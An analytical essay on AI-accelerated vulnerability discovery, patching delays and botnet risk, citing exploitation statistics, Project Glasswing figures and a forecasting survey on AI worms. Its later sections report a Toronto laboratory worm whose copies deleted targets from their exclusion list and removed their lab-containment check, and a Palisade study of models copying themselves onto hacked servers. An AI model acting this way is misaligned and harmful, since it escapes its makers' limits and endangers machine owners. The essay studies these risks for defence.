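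Other sources show the same trend, but their figures differ. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* reports that the median time for flaws to reach the American cybersecurity agency's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 to 5 days, and the mean from 61 to 28.5 days. In early 2026, the Zero Day Clock, a public website, showed a much steeper drop, from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.6 days.

Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, argued that this drop came mostly from problems in the data. The site defined its measure in one place as the time until attackers exploit a flaw and in another as the time until an exploit is available. Few organisations recorded exploitation in 2018, and a CVE record can be dated long after a flaw became public, which makes an n-day look like a zero-day. The site counted 320 zero-days for 2024, whereas Jericho's database had 89. Jericho works on a commercial rival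 to the site's sources, but Charrier and colleagues' figure of 78 supports the lower number.

### What a stable exploited share implies

VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE records for 2026 by November 13. CVE.ICU, which keeps a separate count, had 97,664 the next morning, about twice its total of 48,150 for all of 2025. Cornelißen reports that the share of flaws attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 percent despite the increase.

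Attackers ignore nearly all new flaws, but a stable share of a growing total means that they exploit more of them. At 1.4 percent, the number exploited is about 670 for the 2025 total and about 1,400 for VulnCheck's 2026 total. Attackers would have gone from about 13 newly exploited flaws a week to about 31. If they had only enough time or skill for a fixed number, the share would have fallen by half when the total doubled. The stable share suggests that they have kept up with the growing number of new flaws.

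In the model's slow-exploit case, doubling the supply of exploits is enough for a botnet to persist. Doubling the number of exploited flaws would have this effect only if the new flaws were as useful to botnets as the old ones, and many may not be. Each flaw counts equally in the catalogue, whether it is in a program with a few hundred users or a router with millions. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported in July that attackers had exploited about 1 percent of the flaws found with AI, slightly less than the share for all flaws. A VulnCheck researcher told him that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

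The Zero Day Clock no longer divides exploited flaws by published ones. More organisations are now allowed to issue CVE numbers, so the number of records can grow without any growth in the number of flaws. That does not explain the growth in the lists of exploited flaws. This makes the stable share more worrying, because if part of the growth in the total is only better record-keeping, attackers are exploiting a rising share of the flaws that would have been recorded anyway.

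However, better monitoring could also inflate the number of exploited flaws. VulnCheck recorded attacks on eight OpenEMR flaws, none of them on the American agency's list. Without VulnCheck's decoys, they might not have counted as exploited anywhere. The count tends to be too low for recent flaws, because attackers may still start exploiting them.

Google's narrower count suggests a real increase. Greig reports that 141 flaws were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That is a rise of two-thirds, from about 11 a month to 18. Rapid7 found an earlier increase in the number of newly disclosed serious flaws that were exploited, from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. Based on these counts, the supply of exploits has probably grown substantially, though it may not have doubled. The counts do not show how much of the growth is due to attackers'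 use of AI.

Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends that security teams prioritize fixes by evidence of exploitation, exposure and business impact as well as severity scores. This makes the growing backlog more manageable, since a team can begin with the 1.4 percent. But evidence of exploitation appears only after attackers have started, so an operator who infects many machines on the first day has already gained by then.

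### Elite exploits and destructive worms

Halstead and Righetti (2026) ask what would happen if AI made the best exploits much easier to write. Their report for the research organisation GovAI, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, covers worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data. They argue that the main bottleneck for such worms is the "elite exploit", which spreads without any action by the user, lets the attacker run code with high privileges, and works against widely used software.

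Halstead and Righetti's main historical evidence is the April 2017 leak in which a group called the Shadow Brokers published elite exploits developed by the U.S. National Security Agency. Within two months, two destructive worms had used them. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that worse versions could have caused around $100 billion. The timing suggests that an elite exploit was what the attackers had lacked. But they also note that states have carried out the recent major worm attacks, so the leak is better evidence of what a capable organisation can do with an elite exploit than of what a lone hacker could do.

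To estimate the effect of AI, they ran a small survey with the Forecasting Research Institute between July 2025 and January 2026. Each wave had 17 to 21 respondents, a mix of cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. The respondents compared two scenarios. In one, AI did not improve further. In the other, a study at the end of 2025 found that frontier AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. Respondents were asked to assume that the model had no safeguards and anyone could download it.

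In the second scenario, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti built a separate risk model that multiplies how capable attackers are, how willing they are and how much harm they could do. They used it to estimate that the increase in expected damage from the first major worm was roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

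The authors call these figures order-of-magnitude guides, which is reasonable because the sample was small and respondents disagreed widely about how willing states were to attack and how capable mid-level hackers were. Respondents had also already read an earlier version of the report, so their broad agreement with it is weaker support than independent agreement would be.

The median expert in the survey expected AI to reach the elite-exploit threshold in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Both groups answered before Mythos Preview, and Halstead and Righetti consider the forecasts conservative. When they wrote, they did not think AI had reached the threshold, because nobody had released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards, but they found it hard to rule out that such a version would reach it.

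Respondents also considered two ways to reduce the risk: keeping models on the developer's servers with safeguards, and giving trusted defenders access four months before a public release. The median respondent in each group thought both would help. But several doubted that four months was enough, and respondents noted that skilled attackers could probably get around the safeguards.

### Whether botnets need elite exploits

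Most botnets have grown without elite exploits. Mirai, for example, spread through default passwords and one exploit for home routers. Old flaws also remain useful to attackers for years. In the first week of September 2026, decoys run by the Shadowserver Foundation, a security nonprofit, still recorded attacks on flaws published in 2017, 2018 and 2019, according to the Zero Day Clock. As in the simple model, an elite exploit would matter mainly to an operator who wants to infect well-maintained computers.

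AI could thus affect botnets before it reaches the threshold in the survey. A flaw in one popular router is enough to add many bots, even if the exploit works on nothing else. Each such exploit would usually have a smaller effect than an elite one, because it is limited to the devices of one manufacturer or model.

The damage estimates apply least to botnets. A destructive worm can do its harm before defenders respond. WannaCry spread for only seven hours before its accidental off switch stopped it, and it still caused about $1 billion in damage. A botnet lost after seven hours would earn its operator very little. The operator needs bots that survive patching, takedowns and cleaning, and an elite exploit helps with these only if the operator can find another once defenders have patched the first.

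Exploits that are easier to produce could matter most for flaws that haven't yet been patched. At present, an operator with a rare and valuable exploit has a reason not to use it on a million machines, since mass use would quickly lead defenders to the flaw. If AI could produce a replacement within days, he would have less reason to hold it back.

The survey's estimates cover only hackers who use AI, not an AI that acts for itself. Such an AI could write exploits just as well, but the estimates of willingness to attack would not apply to it, because they are based on what states and criminals stand to gain or lose.

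## Whether AI-written patches reach machines in time

A patch stops an exploit only on machines whose owners have installed it. Before they can install it, somebody has to find the flaw, report it to the program's maintainers, check that the report is right (triage), write the patch and release it. AI has made finding flaws and writing patches much faster, but the other steps still depend mostly on people's time and have sped up much less.

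### What automated repair can do

DARPA, the American defence department's research agency, tested automated repair in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs. Each team entered a system that had to find the flaws, prove each one with an input that triggered it, and write a patch. According to *SoK* (2026), an academic review of the competition, the systems ran without human help, and each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for AI models.

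DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 70 planted flaws, of which the teams together found 54 (77 percent) and patched 43 (61 percent). DARPA's written results give higher rates, 86 and 68 percent, probably because they use a smaller denominator. ARPA-H, an American health research agency, counts 63 challenges in *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, and 54 and 43 out of 63 come to 86 and 68 percent. On either count, the systems patched about four in five of the flaws they found. They also did much better than in the semifinal a year earlier, when they found 37 percent of the flaws and patched 25 percent, according to the written results.

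A patch took 45 minutes on average. The average cost was $152 per successful task, but those tasks included proving that a flaw exists, so the figure isn't the cost of a patch alone. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. A single good system would presumably cost less, because some of that money went to several teams patching the same flaw.

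The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. They produced 11 patches for these flaws, all for Java programs. That is a little discouraging for efforts to contain botnets, since much of the software in routers and cameras is written in C, but six flaws are too few to show that the systems are generally weak at patching C.

Models have improved a lot since then. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that AI models found under 20 percent of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. For repair, good recent figures come from companies working on their own code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that customers of the company's repair tool, Claude Security, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after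 its release. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older model.

Anthropic thinks its customers fixed flaws quickly largely because the code was their own. They didn't have to convince an outside maintainer that a flaw was real, or wait for a volunteer to have time to fix it.

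### Project Glasswing

Open-source programs, by contrast, are often maintained by volunteers, who usually receive bug reports from outside the project. Through Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026, these maintainers have received large numbers of findings from a strong model.

The project has two parts. About 50 partners, most of them makers of widely used software, searched their own code with Mythos Preview and found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month. Outsiders cannot count how many of those the partners have fixed. Anthropic also searched open-source programs itself, and for this part Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard. On November 2, 2026, it showed the following:

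| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Findings that Anthropic reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

The 5,087 reports include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly, without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Anthropic says human review is the slowest step, and the company has confirmed further flaws that it has not had the capacity to report. Maintainers are also short of time, and by May some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly so that they could design patches. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but this presumably covers only the 75 serious flaws that maintainers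 had patched by then, out of the 530 it had reported.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck is much more critical of the numbers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the detailed ledger behind the dashboard. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers and were still pending. Between September 8 and November 2, Anthropic added 11,813 findings to its total but marked only 15 more as fixed. Anthropic had not replied to a request for comment from Poireault's magazine when the article came out.

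Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked both sets of figures and found that they differ because they count different things. The 629 are all the reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, and the 217 are the subset marked "fixed" in the ledger. The larger number seems the right one for botnets, because an owner can install a fix whatever its status in a ledger. It also implies faster patching. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recorded 421 patched flaws on the dashboard in early September, so maintainers released about 208 fixes in two months rather than 15.

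The 629 patches still cover only 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported. That percentage is somewhat unfair to the maintainers, because more than half of the reports entered the ledger after early September, and the industry customarily allows 90 days before publishing a flaw. But even if all 629 patches had been for flaws reported by then, maintainers would have patched only about 27 percent of those flaws. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and has an interest in the argument, as Cornelißen notes, but its main point still holds with the larger count.

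Some of the delay comes from the quality of the reports. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent as serious. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic in the autumn. Of the first 34 he published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor, and nine still awaited a decision. Since October 26, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public entries in its bug tracker, citing an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

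The dashboard's 94.2 percent rate of true findings is consistent with this. The rate covers only the one in six candidates that an outside firm reviewed, and it includes real bugs that somebody had already reported or that maintainers did not intend to fix.

Checking AI findings before reporting them helps maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Cornelißen, who runs a much smaller search of his own, attaches reproducible evidence to every report. He has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. He says that preparing the evidence takes time and limits how many flaws he can report. Checking first moves work from the maintainer to the person reporting, which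 is probably where it belongs, but does not eliminate it.

### How a patch shows attackers the flaw

Attackers can find a flaw by comparing a program before and after it is patched, but writing an exploit for it used to take skill and time.

In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) tested how much of that work a freely available model can now do. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, the corrected code appears in public before the updated browser reaches users. Lee gave the fixes from this interval to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run). It produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at a cost of about $1,000 each. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), Firefox has more than 200 million users.

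Lee's test was controlled and involved no criminals. The exploits also needed the user to click, so they would not have spread like a worm. But a browser is one of the better-defended programs on a computer, and $1,000 is little money to a criminal who rents out a botnet. An AI acting for itself could do the same if it had the hardware.

Firefox users at least get the fix soon afterwards. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses fixes that don't reach some users, because maintainers made them in a project's main code but never carried them over to the version those users run. Nisimi calls these backport gaps. They used to be very hard to find, but now attackers can find them easily, as can the maintainers who could close them.

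If defenders keep quiet about a flaw until they are sure that owners will install the fix, someone else, possibly a criminal, may find it first. The Glasswing ledger suggests that other people do find the same flaws. The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two in early September to about 1,670 in early November. Garrity had also found 18 flaws that maintainers patched before Anthropic told them. Some of the duplicates may be the same model finding the same flaw twice, but VulnCheck's explanation, that other people find a flaw if it sits unreported for long enough, is plausible for many of them.

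So publishing a patch quickly is probably right wherever machines install it quickly. Quick installation matters more as attackers get faster at turning patches into exploits.

### How long installation takes

Companies typically take about three months to install patches. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to exploit and 107 days for the rest. Moody's, the credit-rating company, used data from February 2026 on flaws disclosed over the previous two years, so the figures mostly predate the surge in flaws found by AI. Moody's warns that patching times may have changed since.

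Exploitation usually starts much sooner. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes the figure in its title from the security company Rapid7's measurements for the third quarter of 2026. If companies patch at a constant rate with a median of 87 days, about 95 percent of their vulnerable machines are still unpatched after a week. AI does not seem to be the main reason for the attackers' speed. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Rapid7 saw AI in only 8 percent of the incidents it tracked, although investigators may often be unable to tell whether attackers used it.

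Late patching still has some value. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, examined 1,656 flaws on the American cybersecurity agency's list of exploited flaws and found a median of 272 days between a flaw's publication and its confirmed exploitation, with 47 percent taking over a year. Heaton dates exploitation by the flaw's appearance on the list, which can come long after the first attack, so the true intervals are shorter. But operators do keep using old flaws, and a machine patched in the fourth month after a flaw's publication is protected from attacks that use that flaw in the fifth.

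In the slow-exploit case of the simple model, however, replacing the 30-day average patching time with the median of 87 days raises R from 0.59 to about 2.2. A botnet would then persist without any help from AI.

AI is adding to the number of patches that owners have to install. On October 13, 2026, Microsoft released fixes for more than 1,400 flaws, compared with 1,261 in all of 2020. In September it had fixed nearly 1,000, which was already about ten times the normal monthly number (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). Microsoft credits language models for the number of flaws found, and Krebs presumes that AI also wrote many of the patches.

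Automated repair works in this case, where one company has its own source code, its own staff and a monthly release date. The trouble comes afterwards, as Faghani's backlog argument would suggest. Speeding up the earlier steps has made installation harder. Krebs reports that security experts warn the unusually large batches are putting extra strain on the company teams that test updates before installing them.

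The teams can start with the flaws attackers are known to exploit. Of the more than 4,000 flaws Microsoft had fixed, only 26 had appeared on the American agency's list in 2026.

Even with good priorities, defenders can face more critical flaws in a month than they can handle. Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) describes a run of critical disclosures in October, nicknamed "Black October", that included flaws in the web language PHP and the code-hosting software GitLab. Lambert mentions reports that emergency responders were strained, but takes this as a sign that the system was working, since people were at least being brought in to patch. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), written after the same PHP flaws, argues that fixes are only the beginning and that shared software needs sustained investment. These views are compatible, because an emergency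 effort can get a few dangerous flaws patched quickly but is hard to keep up month after month.

### Home computers and devices without updates

Moody's figures are about organisations. Households have no team to test updates, which speeds up patching because a home computer can simply install whatever the manufacturer sends. With automatic updates, 1,400 fixes in one month take hardly more of the owner's attention than 100. The delay then depends mostly on the manufacturer and on when the owner next restarts the machine.

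Whether patches reach machines also depends on the manufacturer continuing to send updates. Microsoft had planned to end them for Windows 10 in October 2025. After protests it added a free year, and in 2026 it added another, to October 2027. These business decisions kept patches going to many ordinary computers and required no new technology.

Routers vary more. Deutsche Telekom could update its customers' routers remotely after the Mirai attack, but many other routers, cameras and cheap TV boxes depend on an owner who looks for an update, or on a manufacturer that has stopped making them. The more than 500,000 machines that Censys found running Boa give some idea of the scale, but Boa is only one discontinued program, and the share of all home devices without updates is harder to establish. In the simple model's slow-exploit case, a botnet persists even if only about 3 percent of machines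 are never patched.

Fixing a flaw at its source can fail to protect these devices, even when everyone involved does good work. Anthropic's list of published findings includes flaws in dnsmasq, a small networking program found in many home routers, and in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. After the maintainers fix such a component, each manufacturer has to build the fix into a new package for each model, and the package has to reach the owner. If a manufacturer has abandoned a model, its owners won't get the fix. They may even be worse off, because attackers can learn of the flaw from the published change, and it will stay open for as long as the device is in use.

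From December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers that sell connected products in the EU to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. Security updates will have to install automatically by default where that is feasible for the product, and owners will be able to opt out. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting.

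This could do more against botnets than a better patch-writing model, since it acts on devices where the patching rate is now close to zero. But it will work slowly because, apart from the duty to report, the Act does not generally apply to products already on the market before December 2027, so a TV box bought in 2025 gets nothing from it. A device can also outlive its five years of support. Botnets draw on devices worldwide, and a rule for products sold in Europe helps elsewhere only if manufacturers ship the same software everywhere.

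### Whether defenders or attackers gain more

Defenders have some advantages. A company that owns a program can give an AI model the source code, while an attacker often has only the compiled program. This helps Microsoft a good deal, but it doesn't help open-source projects in the same way because attackers can read their code too.

A defender such as Mozilla can also fix a flaw once and protect everyone who installs the new version, whereas an attacker has to break into each machine separately, even if software does the work. Anthropic argues that developers could eventually use such models to catch most flaws before they release a program. That would reduce the supply of exploits for new software, but not for the devices that people already own.

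Defenders can contain a botnet without protecting every machine, provided that R stays below 1. The operator needs many machines, so one hole is enough only if it exists in a widely used product. The common claim that a defender has to close every hole while an attacker needs only one is therefore much less true of botnets than of a break-in at a particular company, where it is roughly true.

I think most accounts understate how much attackers gain from not having to test their code. An exploit is still good if it crashes one target in ten, but an update that did the same would be a disaster, so whoever releases or installs it has to be careful.

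AI could do much of the testing, but a hospital would still have to decide whether to risk installing the update on the machines it depends on, and attackers can act without waiting for that decision.

### The length of the head start

Defenders' best chance may be that they get the strongest models first. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures that lead with an index of cyber skill from the research group Epoch AI. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on the index was GLM-5.3, which scored as high as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier.

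The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, gets a similar result. In July it estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then found that Kimi, whose weights were released in November, matched Mythos 5, a model from June, on three simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while the models anyone can download have become more skilled. This also weakens one reason Halstead and Righetti gave for thinking that AI had not yet made elite exploits easy, which was that nobody had released a model like Mythos without strong safeguards. But it does not settle whether AI has made them easy, because breaking into a simulated network is a different task from writing an elite exploit.

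Patching uses up most of a six- or seven-month lead. Suppose defenders find a flaw on the first day, the patch takes two weeks, and companies install it at the rate Moody's found for flaws nobody has exploited yet. About 30 percent of the machines would still be vulnerable after six and a half months. Half would be vulnerable after four months, the head start that Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents about. Both figures are optimistic, since defenders will not find every flaw on the first day.

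Glasswing's open-source search is a real example that covers a similar period. Almost seven months after the project began, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and Anthropic warns that released patches may not be widely installed. If companies cut their median installation time to two weeks, almost no regularly patched machine would still be exposed to a flaw found at the start of the same six and a half months by the end of them. Faster installation would therefore help defenders more than another month's lead over open-weight models.

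The lead also depends on attackers using open-weight models. A criminal who uses prompts to get around a closed model's safeguards, as the man in TrendAI's logs partly did with Gemini, is not six months behind. A leading model that acted against its developer's wishes would have no lag, because it would be as capable as the best models defenders were relying on.

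## A laboratory worm that chose its attack for each machine

Faster patching works best against a worm that depends on one flaw. WannaCry, for example, spread through a single flaw in Windows file sharing, so it could not break into a computer that had the right patch. In June 2026 Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, published tests of a worm that examined each machine, identified likely weaknesses and wrote an attack to exploit them, rather than using one fixed method.

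A conventional worm carries ready-made attacks and moves on if none of them fits a machine. The laboratory worm used a language model to produce an attack for each machine, and if an attempt failed, the model could use the error message to try something else. The worm could therefore exploit weaknesses that differ from one machine to the next, such as a badly configured service or a password left in a file.

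### How the worm worked

The worm used one open-weight language model from 2025, which the researchers did not retrain. The model fits on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. According to Guan and colleagues, models of this size lose track of long tasks, repeat failed attempts and make mistakes in code. The researchers compensated with software around the model that divided an attack into stages, kept notes on what the worm had learned, looked up reference material on the weakness at hand, and made the model drop an approach after repeated failures.

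Most office computers and home devices cannot run such a model. A copy of the worm on a machine without a GPU therefore sent its prompts to a machine that had one and carried out the instructions it received, so even a camera could take part in an attack. The worm was designed to install the model on any machine it took over that had a suitable GPU, so that it would not depend on the attacker's computers or an AI company.

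No person took part after the launch, but the worm was an AI operator pursuing a goal that people had set. The experiment therefore shows what an AI could do for someone who released it, and is not evidence that an AI would choose to spread for its own ends.

The worm got around some of the limits its makers had set. Its code included a list of machines to leave alone, but copies sometimes found the list and deleted the address they were trying to attack. Copies also removed a check that they were running inside the laboratory. The outer barriers, which the worm could not reach, held throughout. A criminal or a government that released such a worm could not count on limits written into the worm itself.

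### Results on the test network

The test network imitated a company's, with 33 virtual machines that could all reach one another. The researchers planted at least one weakness in each machine, using catalogued software flaws and bad practices such as default passwords. They ran 15 seven-day trials, each starting with one copy of the worm on one machine.

On average, the worm identified 31.3 of the planted weaknesses, gained administrator rights on 23.1 of the 33 machines (70 percent) and started a copy of itself on 20.4 (62 percent). The longest chain of copies had seven generations. Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm*, reported that it broke into nearly three-quarters of the machines. That follows the researchers' figure of 73.8 percent of the network, which is actually the 23.1 machines divided by the 31.3 weaknesses identified.

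Single attempts were much less successful. Guan and colleagues report that the worm identified the weakness in 82 percent of attempts, that 44 percent of exploitation attempts worked, and that it copied itself to 88 percent of the machines it had taken over. Their counts for the individual machines add up to a lower rate for breaking in:

| Kind of machine | Machines | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
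|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux servers and workstations | 20 | 657 | 200 | 30% |
| Linux machines meant to have a GPU | 5 | 108 | 56 | 52% |
| Devices (printer, camera, home gateway, industrial sensor) | 4 | 91 | 50 | 55% |
| Windows machines | 4 | 140 | 31 | 22% |
| All | 33 | 996 | 337 | 34% |

44 percent of 82 percent is about 36 percent, close to the overall 34 percent, so the 44 percent probably covers only attempts in which the worm had found the right weakness. The worm still took over most of the network because its copies kept retrying machines that had resisted earlier attempts.

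In two-thirds of the failed exploits, the worm chose a suitable approach but wrote faulty code, with errors such as a misplaced quotation mark. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, so an operator could probably achieve higher success rates now.

Botnet operators might not get the same high rate on real devices, because the four "devices" in the experiment were virtual machines running a small version of Linux. A real camera might have too little memory for even the lightest part of the worm, and the experiment did not test this.

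Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm took over these machines in 41 of 67 attempts. The test network had no internet connection, so the worm looked up the flaws in a stored collection, although Goldman writes that it could read new advisories online in real time. For two of the flaws, the worm needed only a single document with public exploit instructions, and 28 of 40 attempts succeeded.

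The model was therefore adapting other people's instructions, which is easier than working out an exploit from a patch. That may be enough for a botnet operator, because this worm needed only a new document to add an exploit, while Mirai's copycats had to release a new version. This may save little time, though, since human attackers were exploiting the third flaw, in a programming tool called Marimo, within ten hours of its disclosure.

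### Whether patching could stop such a worm

Each catalogued flaw appeared on only one machine, so patching any one of them would have protected at most one of the 33 machines. This is strong evidence that patching a single flaw does not stop worms of this kind.

Patching everything would have helped much more. On 15 of the machines, the planted route to full control included a catalogued flaw. The routes on the other 18 used only weak passwords, exposed services and mistakes in custom software, which no vendor will ever patch. The worm took over about 12 of those 18 in an average run, so it would presumably still have taken over roughly half its usual total on a fully patched network.

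To protect the 18, somebody would have to change settings and passwords or correct the custom programs. One fix can protect several machines. On five of the 33, the planted way in was a login that the worm had to find elsewhere on the network, so securing the machine that held the password could have protected both that machine and the one the password opened.

It is unclear how much of this breadth came from the model's reasoning. Operators already collect exploits without AI; RondoDox, for example, exploits more than 50 flaws. Guan and colleagues report no comparison with a conventional worm that carried ready-made attacks for the same catalogued flaws. But they did find that their worm performed about as well without Metasploit, a widely used collection of exploits.

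A ready-made attack may well work better than a generated one against a well-known flaw. The adaptive worm succeeded in only 8 of 30 attempts against the Windows flaw that WannaCry used. On another machine, it exploited the flaw behind the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax once in 54 attempts. Generated attacks therefore have their clearest advantage on the 18 machines where a catalogue of exploits would have helped little.

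### Whether breadth makes up for slowness

SQL Slammer, the fastest worm on record, had a single attack, which used a flaw in Microsoft's database software that the company had already patched. The worm appeared on January 25, 2003. At first the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). Within ten minutes it had infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines.

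The same researchers explain Slammer's speed in *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003). The whole worm fitted into one small packet of data, and an infected machine could send copies without waiting for replies. Early in the outbreak, the average infected machine tried about 4,000 addresses per second. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines.

Many networks began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which relieved congestion but came too late to limit the spread. The filters helped because every copy sent the same recognisable packet to a port (a numbered channel for network traffic) that few important services used. With an adaptive worm, defenders have no single packet to block or flaw to patch.

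The laboratory worm spread slowly enough to give defenders time. It took about five days to reach half of its 33 machines, because each target required hundreds of queries to the model. Going from one machine to 16 in five days means doubling about every 30 hours on average, more than 12,000 times as long as Slammer took. Code Red, which was slower than Slammer, doubled every 37 minutes.

The ability to infect more of the machines it reaches cannot make up a difference of that size. In the simple model, R is proportional to both the infection rate and the share of vulnerable machines. That share was about 4 percent in the slow-exploit case, so a worm able to enter every machine would raise R by a factor of 25 at most.

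A botnet does not have to grow explosively, because even a slow worm can keep R above 1 if cleaning takes weeks. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. In that time, the laboratory worm would have taken most of its network. However, a worm this noisy might be noticed sooner than a careful human intruder.

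The worm as a whole took over about three machines a day. If it had kept up that pace while defenders cleaned each machine a day after infection, only about three would have been infected at any time. The same one-day response would have been useless against Slammer.

This calculation assumes that the worm does not speed up as it grows. The simple model predicts exponential growth, but growth in the experiment was linear at first, probably because each trial had a roughly fixed amount of computing power that additional copies had to share. A worm that acquired GPUs as it spread could accelerate, and one that found none could spread more slowly than in the test.

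Slowness would matter most on a network where few machines are vulnerable. Slammer lost almost no time when an attempt failed. The laboratory worm made only about ten attempts a day, and a third of them succeeded because every machine had a weakness. If one machine in 50 had been vulnerable, the worm would have gained a new machine about every two weeks. An operator could waste fewer attempts by using ordinary scanning software to choose likely targets, as botnets already do. Even so, testing on a network where every machine was vulnerable exaggerated this worm's ability to spread more than it would have exaggerated a fast worm's.

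### Copying the model to new machines

In the main trials, a shared pool of 30 GPUs outside the network answered all the worm's queries, so the trials did not test whether the worm could supply its own computing power. The copies passed their queries back through the chain to the machine where the trial had started. That machine was a single point of failure, because disconnecting it would have cut every copy off from the model. Guan and colleagues write that their design has no single point of failure, which may be true of the design even though it was not true of the network they tested.

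The researchers separately tested whether the worm could install the model on the five machines meant to have GPUs. The worm started with administrator passwords, and it got the model running and launched a copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts. Copying the worm without the model worked in 30 of the 32.

The researchers also helped the worm copy itself. On its own, the model often failed to install the software a new copy needed, so they wrote tools to do it, and the 88 percent success rate depends on those tools. The model therefore could not have built the worm unaided, but I doubt that this makes the threat much smaller, because a criminal who built such a worm would write tools too.

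No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment, and the researchers restrict access to the worm's code. The nearest parallel is a study published a month earlier by Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade. They told AI models to break into a server, copy a model onto it and start that model running. In the 48 runs in which it did not refuse, the best of the small open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B, gained administrator's rights 28 times and completed the task 16 times. The copying step therefore worked in 57 percent of the runs that reached it, not far from the 69 percent in the Toronto test.

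Qwen also spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. The targets in this one demonstration were easy because each server had a single simple flaw and no defences, and the model had the address to attack.

Two teams using different software thus found that a small open-weight model can install itself on a hijacked machine, but often fails. Such failures may become less common as models improve. Under the same conditions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 percent. Both copied a Qwen model because they had no access to their own files. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is finding hackable servers with suitable GPUs.

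### The missing defenders

The test network had no antivirus software or active firewall, and nobody was monitoring it. In Live Science's *You can't patch your way out of it*, Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, called the experiment a proof of concept in a "target-rich test environment." He thinks even basic monitoring could have flagged the worm's scanning and repeated break-in attempts.

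Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, told Goldman that defenders could also notice the large model files moving across a network. That would help less against this worm than it seems, because only machines with GPUs receive the model, and the rest receive a much smaller program.

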